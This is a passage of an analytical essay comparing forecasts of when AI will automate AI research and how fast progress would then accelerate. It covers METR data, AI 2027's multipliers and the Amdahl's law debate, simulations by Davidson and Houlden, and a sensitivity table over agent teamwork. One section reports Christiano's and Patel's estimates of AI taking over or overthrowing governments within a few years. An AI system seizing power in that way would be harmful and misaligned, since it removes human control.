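METR's estimate has changed several forecasts of the date. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its forecasters now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that matches the field's best people, works faster than they do and costs little enough for a company to run many copies. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland,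 previously had a median of about 2030. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. In much of the discussion he describes, the main thing people still contribute is "research taste", the ability to come up with good ideas and pick the promising ones. On this view, the date depends on better models, because a thousand agents with poor taste could run many pointless experiments.

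Naam thinks such dates are too early. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. One measure is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. On real work at OpenAI, this length grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's tests would predict. Naam argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier.

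He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI has. The two sides are therefore partly looking at different companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's report on Anthropic is "missing too much" after the company's cuts. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

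### Forecasts of the speed

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different values for their assumptions. They start from the moment when AI takes over all the research, and they hold the number of chips fixed. These are the chances they give, to one significant figure:

| Overall AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 20% | 10% |

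Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and the first ChatGPT. To make that much progress in a year through software alone, software has to improve at an average of six times its old pace. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for the first jump is eightfold, which would bring four years of overall progress in a year even if the pace never rose again. Ten years of progress in a year requires an average of 20 times the old pace, which would take either an unusually large first jump or a feedback loop that keeps accelerating for a long time.

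They also tried allowing for the time it takes to train each new model, which hardly changed the results. Letting AI's contribution build up gradually over five years raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32 per cent, probably because that version starts with less advanced software and so has more room for improvement. They expect no more than 30 years of progress in a year without a major change in how AI works, but they have little confidence in the specific numbers.

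The forecast by Chan and colleagues is faster, even though it leaves out the first jump in labour. According to Exame (2026), they think progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing gets in the way, at which point a year's research would take about five weeks.

Exame also reports that, according to the same paper, training a large model takes three months or more. At ten times the pace, a laboratory would do two and a half years' worth of research during a three-month run. It could keep up that pace only by shortening its training runs or by finding improvements that don't need them. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* notes that the paper describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

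Noam Brown's forecast in Understanding AI is more cautious. He doesn't rule out a threefold speedup, which would fit a year's progress into four months, but he doesn't soon expect a hundredfold speedup, which would fit it into less than four days.

In the worked example, a threefold gain from a hundredfold increase in labour implies an exponent of ln 3 / ln 100, or 0.24. If experiments don't grow, λ is twice that, or 0.48, near the bottom of Ord's range for agent teams. So Brown's caution about research is compatible with agents that divide their work fairly well but have to share the same chips.

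### *AI 2027* and Amdahl's law

*AI 2027* handles speed differently. Its forecasters first estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI or more chips. They then divided by a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI at each milestone would speed up research. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, an essay on the forecast, lists the median estimates. The last column below keeps the starting multiplier for the whole step:

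| From | To | People alone | Multiplier at the start | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 | 5 months |

Superintelligence in every field has a multiplier of 2,000. The three steps would take people well over a century, but less than two years with AI, and less still if the multiplier rises during each step. The forecast depends heavily on the multipliers. If all were half as large, the steps would take more than three and a half years.

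The essay objects that such large multipliers require AI to speed up almost every part of the work. By Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if the part AI can't speed up takes less than one two-thousandth of the original time, which is one hour a year for someone who works 2,000 hours. AI research also includes collecting data, designing tests, supervising training runs and checking safety, and some of these activities will probably be harder to automate than others. The essay argues that in practice the law often starts to matter when engineers try to make something just twice as fast.

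The *AI 2027* forecasters had anticipated this with the example of an imaginary AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, a task that takes half of researchers' time. Such an AI could still more than double the pace of research, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. The essay replies that this works only if progress is one factor multiplied by another, while real research has many parts that can't make up for each other so easily. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill that AI may learn late.

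Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that the objection overlooks the definition of a superhuman AI researcher: a system at least as good as the best people at every part of the job, about 30 times as fast, and 30 times as numerous. Even if nobody could split the work at all, it would get done 30 times as fast.

Adding each researcher's speed to Amdahl's law shows how much this reply matters. Suppose a tenth of the work is serial. Thirty ordinary researchers would be 7.7 times as fast as one, and no number of them could be more than ten times as fast. If each of the 30 works at 30 times normal speed, the serial part speeds up too, and together they are about 230 times as fast as one ordinary researcher. Adding more copies still has a limit, but that limit is now 300 times the speed of one ordinary researcher instead of ten.

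Thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner, so Greenblatt says a case against large multipliers has to rest on the shortage of computing power. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, making researchers think 30 times as fast makes research only 5.5 times as fast if the number of chips is fixed. This limit affects *AI 2027* more than Amdahl's law does.

The essay's author accepted that the Amdahl objection rested largely on a misunderstanding of the milestones, and instead questioned an earlier stage of the forecast. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at everything a laboratory does, getting there from a superhuman coder could take far longer than the forecast allows. That would delay automation without slowing research afterwards. Greenblatt thought the multipliers were too high, but that the estimated times for people working without AI were somewhat too long.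 On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the one in *AI 2027*, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in November 2026, speaking only for himself, though he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster. He sees a high risk of AI taking over from humans within three years.

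Christiano later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a reasonable chance that within a year companies would produce AI much better than people at almost everything. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view, which is that there is a one in three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government.

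Christiano says no quantitative model can settle the risk of a takeover, and any number for it is somebody's opinion. Mother Jones calls the idea of a government being overthrown by May 2027 an outlier even among people who worry about an AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

Patel compares AI research with mathematics in more detail in an essay quoted on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved a famous problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI will make similar progress in AI research because the field rewards the same strengths, persistence and a talent for connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and because a computer can check the answers. He writes that where developers can have AI practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, it has gone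 from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

He then estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a human researcher, because today's AI works about ten times as fast as a person and an automated researcher would also work nights and weekends. The estimate is roughly right but slightly high. A week has 168 hours, about four times a 40-hour working week, which gives a factor of about 40.

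This gain comes from faster researchers, so λ doesn't reduce it. But mathematics is a poor guide to how much the extra work is worth in AI research, because mathematicians don't need experiments. One commenter on the *AI 2027* essay imagines a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all working at 1,000 times normal speed, and expects mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast. If those mathematicians were AI researchers, most of them would be waiting for chips. If experiments are held fixed and matter as much as labour, 50 times as much work from each researcher makes research about seven times as fast. A year's progress then takes 52 days, rather than the seven it would take if research sped up in proportion to the work.

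Results are also easier to check in mathematics. Software can check a proof, but finding out whether an idea improves a large model may require training one. Patel's comparison is therefore more convincing about which skills AI could learn, and so about when research could be automated, than about how fast progress would be afterwards.

### If λ were 0.3 instead of 0.7

Some of these forecasts would change a great deal if agents worked together badly. The table compares two values of λ. Every row except the one for Chan and colleagues assumes that experiments don't grow and count as much as labour:

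| Forecast or example | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredfold rise in labour: time for a year's software progress | 73 days | 183 days |
| Davidson and Houlden: overall progress in the first year after the median jump | 4.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Chan and colleagues: time until progress is ten times as fast | 3 years | 7 years |
| Brown: labour needed for a threefold speed-up | 23 times | 1,500 times |
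| Christiano: gain from a billion agents in place of 3,000 researchers, counting numbers alone | 86 times | 7 times |

In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, 30 copies replace each researcher, which multiplies the pace by 30^(λ/2). That factor is 2.8 at their λ of 0.6, 3.3 at 0.7 and 1.7 at 0.3. If their median eightfold jump changes in proportion, it becomes 9.5-fold at λ = 0.7 and 4.8-fold at λ = 0.3. Overall progress speeds up by half that factor, so at λ = 0.3 the median case would no longer reach three years' progress in one year unless the feedback loop accelerated it.

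The row for Chan and colleagues uses the basic growth equation. If AI does all the research, the growth rate of software rises in proportion to A^(λ−β), and solving the equation for the moment when growth is ten times its starting rate gives

waiting time = 0.9 / ((λ − β) × starting growth rate)

If past progress fixes r, which equals λ/β, then λ − β is proportional to λ, and the time needed to reach ten times the old pace is inversely proportional to λ. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.4 gives a year and a half, so 0.7 gives three years and 0.3 gives seven. Like their estimate, these figures leave out the first jump in labour. A laboratory that suddenly gained millions of researchers could reach that pace much sooner, even with a low λ.

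The row for Christiano covers only part of his forecast. At λ = 0.3, a billion agents no better or faster than today's researchers would make a year's progress in about 54 days, much slower than an overnight transformation. But Christiano expects the agents to be better and faster too, and a low λ doesn't reduce the gains from higher quality and speed.

*AI 2027* relies on the number of AI copies mostly at its first milestone, the superhuman coder. The company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human research engineers, so the choice between λ = 0.7 and λ = 0.3 could change the first multiplier by a factor of about two. The multiplier's later rise to 250 and then 2,000 comes mainly from AI researchers that are far better than any person, and experiments that only add copies of one model can't test that rise.

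Poor teamwork among AI agents wouldn't change Patel's factor of 50, and it would hardly change the AI Futures Project's new dates for automation, which rest mainly on the measured pace at Anthropic. A sceptic about those forecasts needs evidence that models are improving more slowly than METR found, or that chips will limit even the fastest researcher. Poor teamwork would be a good reason to expect a slower takeoff once AI does the research, but only a weak reason to expect automation itself to come late.
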